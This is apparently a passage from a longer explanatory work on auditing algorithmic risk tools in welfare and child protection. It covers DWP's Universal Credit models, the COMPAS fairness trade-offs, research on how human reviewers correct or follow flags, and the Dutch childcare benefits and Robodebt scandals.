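Even a random sample of claims leaves out people who never made one. In Togo, according to an article on Devpolicy Blog, the government used mobile phone records to choose recipients of emergency cash during the pandemic. In rural areas the method identified 47 per cent of poor people, compared with 33 per cent when the government selected by place alone. But recipients needed access to a phone and a valid SIM card, so the 15 per cent of people in households without a phone risked missing out however accurate the model was. Checking phone users' records would not have revealed them.

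### Universal Credit reviews

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) checks existing claims through Targeted Case Review, a programme it began in 2022. Claimants have two weeks to provide evidence such as bank statements, and DWP may suspend their payments if they miss the deadline. DWP completed about 924,000 reviews in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

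DWP is testing a machine-learning model to help choose which claims to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP's most senior official, Dame Sarah Healey, said the trial would operate under existing safeguards and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. Staff will continue to make all decisions about payments.

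The same article cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab which found that only 21 per cent of reviews identify payment errors. This figure covers reviews in general. The National Audit Office gives almost the same rate, 20 per cent, for 2024–25, and explains that DWP was then choosing cases by simple rules or at random. The figure is therefore more useful as a baseline for the new model than as a test of it.

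It is hard to say how good that baseline was. DWP also checks a random sample of claims each year for its official fraud and error statistics, and 24 per cent of the claims in that sample were wrong. That rate is higher than the rate for cases chosen by rules, but the two cannot be compared directly because the annual exercise counts any discrepancy of 10p or more, while the review programme looks for larger errors. In an equality analysis from October 2024, DWP claimed that targeting raised the proportion of reviews that found errors by around 12 percentage points compared with random selection. If that is right, random reviews must have found errors in roughly 8 to 12 per cent of claims by the programme's own standard.

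The trial could test the new model by reviewing three sets of claims, chosen by the model, by the old rules and at random, and judging them all by the same standard. DWP already selects some reviews at random to check for new types of error. Comparing the success rates would show how much, if at all, the model improved on the other two methods. Random reviews of claims the model had passed would also show how many errors it was missing.

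### What the published fairness analyses show

DWP's published fairness analysis concerns another model, which it has used since May 2022 to look for fraud in requests for advances. New claimants can receive these advances before their first regular payment. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal assessment from February 2024, which the Public Law Project obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The assessment found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP nevertheless stated in its annual report that the results raised no immediate concerns about discrimination or unfair treatment.

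In July 2025 DWP published a fuller assessment covering 2024–25. For each group, it compared how often the model flagged requests as high-risk with how often caseworkers confirmed that those requests were fraudulent. It considered the result good if the model flagged a group's requests at a rate consistent with that group's level of fraud. By this standard the model flagged too many requests from claimants aged 45 and over and from people who were not UK nationals. DWP approves legitimate requests after a review, with a median delay of one day, but the claimants still have to find and send extra evidence.

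Of the nine characteristics protected by equality law, DWP could analyse only age. It requires data on at least 70 per cent of the people concerned, and too few of those referred had answered its optional equality questionnaire. The assessment therefore doesn't show, for example, whether the model over-refers disabled people, although the 2024 analysis had found a difference for them.

The IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reported in August that information shown to it by DWP had assured it that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. This is consistent with the over-referral of foreign nationals, because other details on a claim can stand in for nationality. Figures on the model's errors are therefore still needed, even with this assurance about its inputs.

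DWP also found that the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud as random selection, which is a better comparison than most agencies can offer. According to its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP sends caseworkers a mixture of high-risk and control cases without showing them the risk score. Caseworkers therefore cannot simply confirm the model's prediction, and DWP gets results for some requests the model would have passed.

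It is still unclear how much fraud the model misses. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that over three years caseworkers rejected about 7,000 requests the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. The National Audit Office puts the savings at £4.4 million, or about £1.5 million a year. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) estimates that fraud and error on advances cost between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25. The model prevented only a few per cent of the losses if the true figure was near the top of that range, but may have prevented most of them if it was near the bottom. Beyond the Vote's summary (2026) of a letter from DWP to Parliament attributes the estimate's imprecision to the lack of a formal programme of random enquiries into advances.

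### What an operator can keep secret

DWP says some of the new review model's criteria must remain confidential to protect the benefit system. It has made similar arguments about the advances model. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, a minister declined to publish trial results because they contained information that fraudsters could use. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says the department also went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

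The risk of gaming is a reasonable argument for keeping the criteria secret, because someone who knew that a particular kind of bank account raised the score could open a different one. It is a much weaker argument for withholding results such as the share of errors that the model missed in each group. Cofone and Strandburg noted that such results would not help applicants game the system.

DWP's conduct suggests that it can release such results. It first withheld its 2024 fairness analysis, saying that publication would make the model less effective, then showed the results to MPs in a private briefing in June 2025 and published the new assessment a month later. In September 2026, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), on the advances model's effectiveness.

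### The COMPAS dispute

DWP compared how often its model selected a group with how often it was right about that group, whereas Amsterdam counted wrongful flags as a share of all applicants. Whether a tool looks biased can depend on the measure used, as researchers found when they argued over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely American defendants are to reoffend.

In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have received a low-risk rating. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

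Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups because Black and white defendants who received one went on to reoffend at about the same rate. Flores and colleagues also found that the tool was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and found that both sides had their facts right. COMPAS scores were approximately calibrated, and a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, but error rates differed widely between them. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff for "high-risk", scores above 4 out of 10, was too low. The gap in error rates remained when Chouldechova raised the cutoff to 7.

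### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that this pattern was not an accident of COMPAS. Four quantities describe how a tool performs on a group:

- p, the base rate: the share of the group who reoffend, or of its claims that contain errors
- V, the precision: the share of the tool's flags that are right
- D, the detection rate: the share of real cases that the tool flags
- F, the false-alarm rate: the share of people or claims in order that the tool flags anyway

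In a group of N claims, p × N contain errors, and the tool correctly flags D × p × N of them. These correct flags make up a share V of all its flags, so there are (1 − V) / V false alarms for every correct flag. The number of false alarms is therefore D × p × N × (1 − V) / V. Dividing by the (1 − p) × N claims that were in order gives Chouldechova's identity:

F = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × D

If two groups have the same precision and detection rate, the last two factors are the same for both, so their false-alarm rates can be equal only if their base rates are equal.

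Suppose an agency's tool checks 1,000 claims from each of two groups. In group A, 300 claims contain errors. The tool catches 180 of them and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 correct claims. In group B, 100 claims contain errors. The tool catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 40 of the 900 correct claims. Precision and detection rate are both 60 per cent for each group, but the tool wrongly flags about 17 per cent of correct claims in group A and about 4 per cent in group B.

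| Measure | Group A | Group B | Can the agency calculate it from flagged claims alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% | No |
| False-alarm rate | 17.1% | 4.4% | Only roughly |
| Wrongful flags as a share of all claims | 12% | 4% | Yes |
| All flags as a share of all claims | 30% | 10% | Yes |

The tool would meet DWP's standard, because it flags each group's claims at exactly the rate at which they contain errors. But a claimant in group A whose claim has no errors is nearly four times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B.

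The agency could cut group A's false-alarm rate to 4.4 per cent by raising the threshold for that group. If precision stayed at 60 per cent, the detection rate would fall to 16 per cent, or about 47 of the group's 300 errors. A higher threshold would probably also raise precision, so the detection rate would fall less, but a flag would then be more reliable for group A than for group B. The agency can choose which measures to equalise, but it cannot equalise the false-alarm rate, precision and detection rate all at once.

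In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If precision and detection rates were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false-alarm rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The gap ProPublica reported was larger because COMPAS also detected a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

Chouldechova also calculated how the gap in false-alarm rates affects people when a flag brings a fixed penalty. Among people who did nothing wrong, the difference between two groups' average penalties equals the penalty multiplied by the difference in their false-alarm rates. If an investigation takes six hours of a claimant's time, claimants who did nothing wrong lose an average of 62 minutes in group A and 16 in group B, a difference that equal precision does not reduce.

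### How far the conflict extends

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores to which no threshold has been applied. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 30 per cent of claims scored 0.30 contain errors. Claims without errors should have the same average score in both groups, and so should claims with errors.

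Their theorem states that a tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate. The reason is short. Let x be the average score of claims in order and y the average score of claims with errors. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

which rearranges to p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, then p must be too. The only escape is for x to be 0 and y to be 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only when it is close to one of these two exceptions.

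The result applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement, so an agency cannot avoid the conflict by returning to caseworkers. The conflict may be harder to notice, though, if caseworkers never write down a probability.

The conflict harms fewer people as tools improve. If the agency's tool had a precision and detection rate of 90 per cent, which few welfare models come near, the false-alarm rates would be 4.3 per cent in group A and 1.1 per cent in group B. The difference would shrink from nearly 13 percentage points to about 3, so it would harm far fewer people. But correct claims in group A would still be nearly four times as likely to be flagged, because that ratio depends only on the base rates when precision and detection are the same for both groups.

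Others reply that calibration is the right measure, as Flores and colleagues argued for COMPAS. Calibration matters because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, if the same score means different risks in different groups, whoever uses the scores has an incentive to treat the groups differently. But a tool can be calibrated without judging anyone individually. A tool that gave every claim in group A a score of 0.30 and every claim in group B a score of 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated if those were the groups' actual rates, but useless for telling correct claims from incorrect ones within either group. The hospital model was also well calibrated, but for cost rather than health need.

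Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, object to both sides of the dispute because both use measures that treat recorded outcomes as the truth. If police are more likely to decide unfairly that members of a minority have broken parole, a tool can match the records perfectly and still reproduce the unfairness. This is a serious problem for COMPAS because researchers in this field generally measure reoffending by new arrests, so some of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent may reflect whom the police arrest.

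An agency can reduce this problem by estimating each group's base rate from random checks that apply the same standard to everyone. If the recorded rates differ only because investigators scrutinised one group more, these checks will remove the conflict between fairness measures.

Loftus and colleagues would instead build a causal model of how the data arose, then ask whether the tool would have given the same person the same result had they belonged to another group. This goes beyond the paired-case test, because changing someone's group in the model also changes whatever it affects, such as their schooling or job history. But several causal models can fit the same data, and in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus accept that researchers need experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them. An agency that took this route would have to choose causal assumptions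 instead of a measure, and would still have to decide which effects of group membership were acceptable.

### Choosing the measure first

None of these results shows which measure of fairness is right. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. A tool that passes on one measure will usually fail on another, so an operator has to choose a measure before it can verify that a tool is fair.

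An operator choosing among these measures can sensibly start with what a flag does to people. When a flag leads to an intrusive investigation, claimants who have done nothing wrong have the most to lose, and the false-alarm rate measures their risk. When a flag leads to extra nursing care, the detection rate matters more, because sick patients whom the tool misses don't get that care. Precision measures how much of the reviewers' time is wasted. It is the easiest of the three to calculate because it requires no information about unflagged cases, and an agency that has not thought about which measure to use may end up using it by default.

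Operators also have a practical reason to choose a measure before they see the results. Amsterdam's first model looked biased against foreign applicants on one measure and against Dutch nationals on another, so an official could have found a figure to defend it or to attack it. An agency can prevent this by publishing, before the test begins, the measure, the groups it will compare and the largest gap it will accept. It should also decide in advance how many unflagged claims it will check in each group, because it cannot calculate a detection rate without those checks.

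## Studies of the people who review flags

When critics point out a tool's errors, operators often reply that a person makes the final decision. Rotterdam's director of income said this about the city's risk score, and DWP says its staff will continue to make every decision about payments. Human review is reassuring only if reviewers reject wrong flags much more often than right ones.

### What an override rate shows

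An agency can easily count how often its reviewers overturn a flag. Suppose they overturn 50 of 1,000 flags, or 5 per cent, and the agency takes this low rate as a sign that the tool is nearly always right. An independent team then rechecks the same cases without seeing the reviewers' decisions and finds that 400 of the flags, or 40 per cent, were unfounded. These figures are invented. Even if every reversal was right, the reviewers caught only

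50 / 400 = 0.125

or one in eight of the unfounded flags. Of the 950 flags they confirmed, 350 were wrong.

The reviewers may have done worse than that. If only 30 of their 50 reversals were right, they caught 30 of the 400 unfounded flags (7.5 per cent) and dismissed 20 sound ones. Overturning 5 per cent of flags at random would have caught about 20 of the 400. If only 50 of 1,000 flags at another agency were unfounded, reviewers with the same override rate might catch them all. The override rate is therefore little evidence of how well reviewers catch unfounded flags until someone has rechecked the cases.

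The agency can recheck a random sample of flags instead of all of them. With a sample of 200, the estimate of 40 per cent would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the reviewers would have caught at most 11 to 15 per cent of the unfounded flags.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's recommendation even when available information shows it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two errors that automation bias produces. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong flag. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the tool did not flag it, as pilots sometimes do when they rely on automated warnings. Earlier research suggests that complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse, and that having to answer to others for a decision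 reduces it.

Researchers at the University of Washington tested how far people follow biased hiring advice. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally well qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants first chose without advice, and later with advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the advice to control how biased it was, using their earlier tests of three common AI systems as a guide. Participants' choices mirrored the bias in the advice. OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*, an AI vendor's summary of what appears to be the same study, reports 528 participants and describes the copying as almost perfect.

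The qualified candidates were equally good, so people could follow the advice without choosing a worse one, and someone who saw only a few recommendations might not have noticed the bias. The experiment therefore shows that a tool's bias can decide close cases, but it is weaker evidence that people would follow a tool when it was plainly wrong.

Walter (2023) cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, which may refer to the same experiment, reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

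Selective adherence means following a tool when its recommendation fits a prejudice and questioning it when it doesn't. It can produce unequal decisions even if the tool makes the same number of mistakes about each group. Suppose the 400 unfounded flags in the example are split evenly between two groups, and the reviewers overturn 40 in the first group and 10 in the second. They have caught 20 per cent of the tool's mistakes about the first group and 5 per cent of those about the second.

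Judges in Kentucky received risk scores to help them set bail. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of Albright's 2019 study, the racial gap in incarceration grew after the scores were introduced, partly because judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants. Researchers cannot tell from court records whether prejudice caused the difference in overrides, because the judges may also have known things that the scores left out.

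### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system they knew might discriminate. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report results from 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

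The applicants were real people from an earlier stage, in which 528 members of the public added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more when an applicant they had chosen did well on the relevant task.

Gaudeul and colleagues assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 477 to decide with advice from a "generic" AI system that used gender and nationality among its inputs, and 474 to decide with advice from a "fair" one that did not. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

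The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on algorithms, rather than automation bias.

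The advice still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those who used the generic system favoured men, and those who used the fair system showed no gender bias. The fair system did not remove the bias against Italian applicants. A reviewer who often disagrees with a tool can still pass on its values, because a modest influence on close choices adds up over many cases.

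The evidence for selective adherence is less clear. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair system to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic system more often when it favoured the same kinds. But the professionals' preferences affected their choices by about the same amount in all three conditions. They seem to have brought these preferences to the task, and there is little sign that the advice made them act on their preferences more than they would have alone.

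Interviews with 13 participants suggest why a warning about discrimination did not help. The participants saw themselves as representing their employer, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. In its summary of the experiment, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

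### When Allegheny County's tool displayed the wrong scores

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better, as researchers learned through an accident. Since August 2016, the workers have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. The first version predicted whether someone would report a child again and whether the county would place the child in foster care. It showed workers the higher of the two predictions as a score from 1 to 20. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, the tool showed a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

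For more than a year, a fault made database queries return zeros for some of the tool's inputs. Many displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, and the worker had some discretion over each one.

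The tool influenced which cases the workers investigated. Before they had it, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards 71 per cent. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 per cent.

They were, however, less likely to investigate when the label was a mistake. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases displayed as mandatory, but 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake. They therefore rejected 43 per cent of the mistaken labels, far more than the one in eight caught in the invented example. A mistaken label here means only that the correct score was below the cutoff, and some of those families may still have needed an investigation.

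Workers were especially good at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 per cent of the others. More than half of the investigated families with understated scores later received services, compared with 15 per cent of the other families investigated in that range. This suggests that the workers had chosen well.

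The reviewers were less successful with scores that were too high. They clearly investigated fewer of the families with inflated scores only when those scores were in the highest range. This weakness matters more to a benefits agency, because its reviewers mostly have to recognise false alarms.

The workers could make these corrections without noticing the fault, because they had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records, which still contained the information that the tool had read as zero. If they judged a case on that evidence, their decision would often agree with the correct score, whatever score the tool showed. Reviewers can therefore correct many individual errors without alerting the operator that the tool is broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that they might also have trusted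 the display and stopped checking the original records.

### Who narrowed the racial gap

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the decisions Allegheny's workers made with those the tool would have made alone. They assumed that, without the workers, every score of 15 or more would lead to an investigation. Under that rule, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The gap in the workers' actual decisions was 9 points.

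The county then sent the researchers a corrected dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations with these results:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
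| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The main finding held in the corrected data, but the comparison is not quite even, because following the tool alone would have led to investigations of about 59 per cent of these children, while the workers investigated about 47 per cent. Cheng and colleagues had chosen the cutoff of 15 partly because it gave a total close to the workers' total in the original data. The tool's gap was larger than the workers' at every other cutoff they tried on that data.

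A smaller gap does not prove that the workers' decisions were better. In the original data, the tool's decisions were accurate for 51.0 per cent of children and the workers' for 46.5 per cent. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which was more accurate.

The workers also disputed the measure of accuracy, which counted later reports and foster-care placements. In interviews with nine caseworkers and four supervisors, some pointed out that divorced parents report each other in retaliation, and that children enter foster care for reasons other than abuse. The workers looked for immediate dangers, such as an empty fridge or a caregiver on drugs. In one case the researchers observed, a family scored 20, but the caseworker saw no use in investigating because the child was already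 in custody. Six caseworkers and three supervisors said the tool's scores were too high for families with a long record of using public services. Black families in the county tend to have more such records, so correcting for this would have narrowed the racial gap even if the workers were not trying to narrow it.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, judge the tool more favourably. They call Cheng and colleagues' comparison "purely theoretical", because the county never intended the tool to act alone. They instead compared decisions on reports from 2010 to 2020, before and after the tool's introduction. Before the tool, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, mostly among high-risk cases, where investigation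 became the default. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48 per cent.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, which is a reason for an independent team to repeat the analysis. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool, although trends from before it was introduced support this.

The two studies could both be right because they make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues show that workers using the tool produced a smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues show that workers using the tool produced a smaller gap than workers had produced without it. An operator who tests only the tool would miss the workers' corrections, and one who looks only at final decisions would not learn how much those decisions depend on experienced staff.

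### Randomised trials

Researchers can measure how a tool changes people's decisions by choosing at random which cases come with a score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) describes the first real-world trial of this kind with a judge, who decided whether to release defendants before trial. In some cases, chosen at random, the judge received a recommendation along with scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool with the same general purpose as COMPAS. The judge decided the other cases without them. Because the cases were chosen at random, any systematic difference between the two sets of decisions would be an effect of the scores and recommendation. But the trial included only one judge, so it can reveal little about how judges in general use such scores.

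Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used the same approach with hundreds of child-protection workers in another American county. Teams of about five people discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. In randomly selected cases among the trial's 4,681, they could also look up a score for the child's predicted risk of entering foster care. They were free to ignore the score, and they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of those decisions.

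Children in the cases with scores later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. Hospital records are a useful outcome because they do not depend on the agency's decisions. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income were about half as large with the scores, but the reductions were not statistically significant, and only 4 per cent of the children were Black. However, teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often.

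The workers did not achieve this by investigating more of the children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score let them concentrate on things it did not cover, such as the family's structure and recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills also used two statistical simulations to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, and concluded that workers and algorithm together probably did better. The study is strong evidence that a score can help experienced people, but less direct evidence that they catch wrong flags, because the score was generally informative and the trial did not introduce errors.

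### Whether oversight rules can protect bad tools

Laws and policies in many countries require a person to oversee automated decisions. Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), surveyed 41 such policies and argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which most research contradicts, and that they therefore make faulty or controversial tools appear legitimate. An agency can adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend because it has promised that a person will check the results. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. Green proposes making institutional oversight the main safeguard, so that responsibility does not rest on individual reviewers.

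De-Arteaga and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Grimon and Mills provide counterexamples to the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Cheng and colleagues quote Green's summary of the research, present their own findings as a contrary case, and warn against broad generalisations about how people and AI systems work together.

Green's argument about legitimacy holds despite these counterexamples, because it requires only that agencies rely on reviewers without finding out whether they succeed. De-Arteaga and colleagues published their evidence about four years after Allegheny introduced its tool, and they had it only because the county disclosed the fault and shared its data. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes it as ironic that the call screeners reduced the tool's biases. The results from Rittenhouse and colleagues and from Grimon and Mills partly answer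 this criticism, since a tool that needs correcting can still improve on unaided decisions.

Walter proposes that agencies use human overseers only where someone has shown that the overseers prevent harm in the case at hand. This rule is sensible for a benefits agency too, because reviewers' success in a child-protection office does not establish that staff who review income discrepancies will do equally well.

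### Why some reviewers did better

The settings in which people succeeded differ in several ways from the hiring and lending experiment, where they did not.

| Condition | Allegheny County | Grimon and Mills's trial | Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information the tool did not use | The allegation, and correct records when the tool misread them | The allegation and the team's knowledge | None |
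| Practice without the tool | Yes, before 2016 | Yes, on cases without scores | Only in their ordinary jobs |
| People to consult | Colleagues and a supervisor | A team of about five | None |
| Cost of disagreeing | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores | None | Lower expected pay |

Access to information the AI system lacks probably matters most. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their AI systems only characteristics that the professionals could also see, so a professional who suspected a mistake had nothing to check it against. A benefits reviewer who reads only the file the tool used is in much the same position, but one who phones the claimant or asks the employer for a payslip can find out that the file is wrong.

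The effect of time is harder to assess. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that having time to inspect the records helped Allegheny's workers. Grimon and Mills's teams had only minutes for each case, but they shared the work, with one person looking up records while another took notes. A reviewer working alone through a long queue would have neither the time nor the help.

Allegheny's workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff hired later would be as good at interpreting the raw records. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, advises agencies with high staff turnover to find ways to preserve their institutional knowledge. An agency could have its reviewers decide some cases before they see the flag, so that new staff also get practice at deciding without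 it.

The extra work of disagreeing may discourage corrections, but it did not prevent them in Allegheny. Cheng and colleagues report that supervisors there rejected 21 per cent of the mandatory labels, although they had to document their reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply a rate of 34 per cent, for a different period and with different rules for which cases to count. An agency that requires a written reason for overturning a flag but not for confirming one makes agreeing easier. It could remove that difference by requiring a short reason for both.

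Reviewers also need to learn when they were wrong. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that before the tool, Allegheny's screeners never found out what happened to families after their recommendations, so they had little chance to improve. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment made a similar complaint.

No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time in a working agency, so their relative importance is uncertain. An agency can still measure how often its own reviewers overturn false flags. It could take 100 past claims that investigators confirmed were in order, attach a false flag to each, and mix them into the reviewers' queue without letting any decision affect the claimants. If the reviewers overturned only 12, the agency would know that its final decisions mostly reflect the tool's values. It should also include enough falsely flagged claims from each group of claimants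 to see whether reviewers correct the tool's mistakes about some groups more often than about others.

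## Inquiries, court rulings and surveys of the people affected

Few agencies test their reviewers by planting false flags. The public more often learns of a flagging system's failure through an inquiry or a court case, which starts with the people harmed and traces the decisions that harmed them. Inquiries can obtain legal advice, minutes and emails, which no test of a tool would reveal. But inquiries mostly examine failures that became scandals, so they can't show how often such systems go wrong.

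### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. O'Sullivan recalls that the government presented its automated search for fraud in these payments as a way to replace caseworkers' discretion with objective risk scores. Officials then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud.

The tax authority's risk model, trained on past cases, scored each application, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Foreign nationals who live in the country lawfully can receive the allowance, so nationality alone did not determine entitlement. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related uses. The regulator also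 found that the tax authority still held records of about 1.4 million people's dual nationality that it should have deleted.

Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff who checked high-scoring applications weren't told why the model had scored them highly, so they couldn't tell when nationality had been the deciding factor. But the model's developers knew that nationality was an input. They could have run one of the easiest paired-case tests, changing only the nationality on a few hundred old applications and comparing the scores.

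*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, dealt mainly with what happened to families once they were under suspicion. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. For example, a hypothetical family that received €12,000, owed €1,500 as its own share and had receipts for €1,400 would have had to repay the full €12,000 because of the missing €100.

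The committee blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative courts. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, had accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021.

The nationality input made foreign applicants more likely to come under suspicion, and the repayment rule imposed ruinous demands on families who did. If the developers had removed nationality from the model, a different mix of families would have been harmed, but each would still have faced the same demand. An agency can't choose a sensible threshold until it knows how much harm a false alarm does, and most of the harm here came from the repayment rule, which was outside the model.

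### Robodebt's visible rule

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt-recovery scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019. The system, which did not use machine learning, compared the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly earnings that benefit recipients had declared. If the two differed and the recipient did not supply payslips or other proof, the system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in each fortnight.

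Suppose a woman earns A$20,800 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. She truthfully declares that she earned nothing while on benefits. Averaging gives

A$20,800 / 26 = A$800 a fortnight

and so assigns her 13 × A$800, or A$10,400, that she never earned in that period. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$325 a fortnight and demand A$4,225. All these figures are invented.

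Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned A$800 every fortnight, so a test on people with steady jobs would have found no errors. Tool B likewise passed every test until the hotel's seasonal staff appeared in the caseload. But people who claim benefits for part of a year are among the least likely to have steady earnings. Anyone who knew the rule could have found the fault by comparing, on paper, two people with the same annual income, one who worked all year and one who worked for half of it.

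A Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not comply with social security law, and that the proposal put to Cabinet did not make this clear. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but the government neither appealed those rulings nor applied them to everyone else. It conceded the point in the Federal Court in November 2019. In 2021, the judge who approved a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

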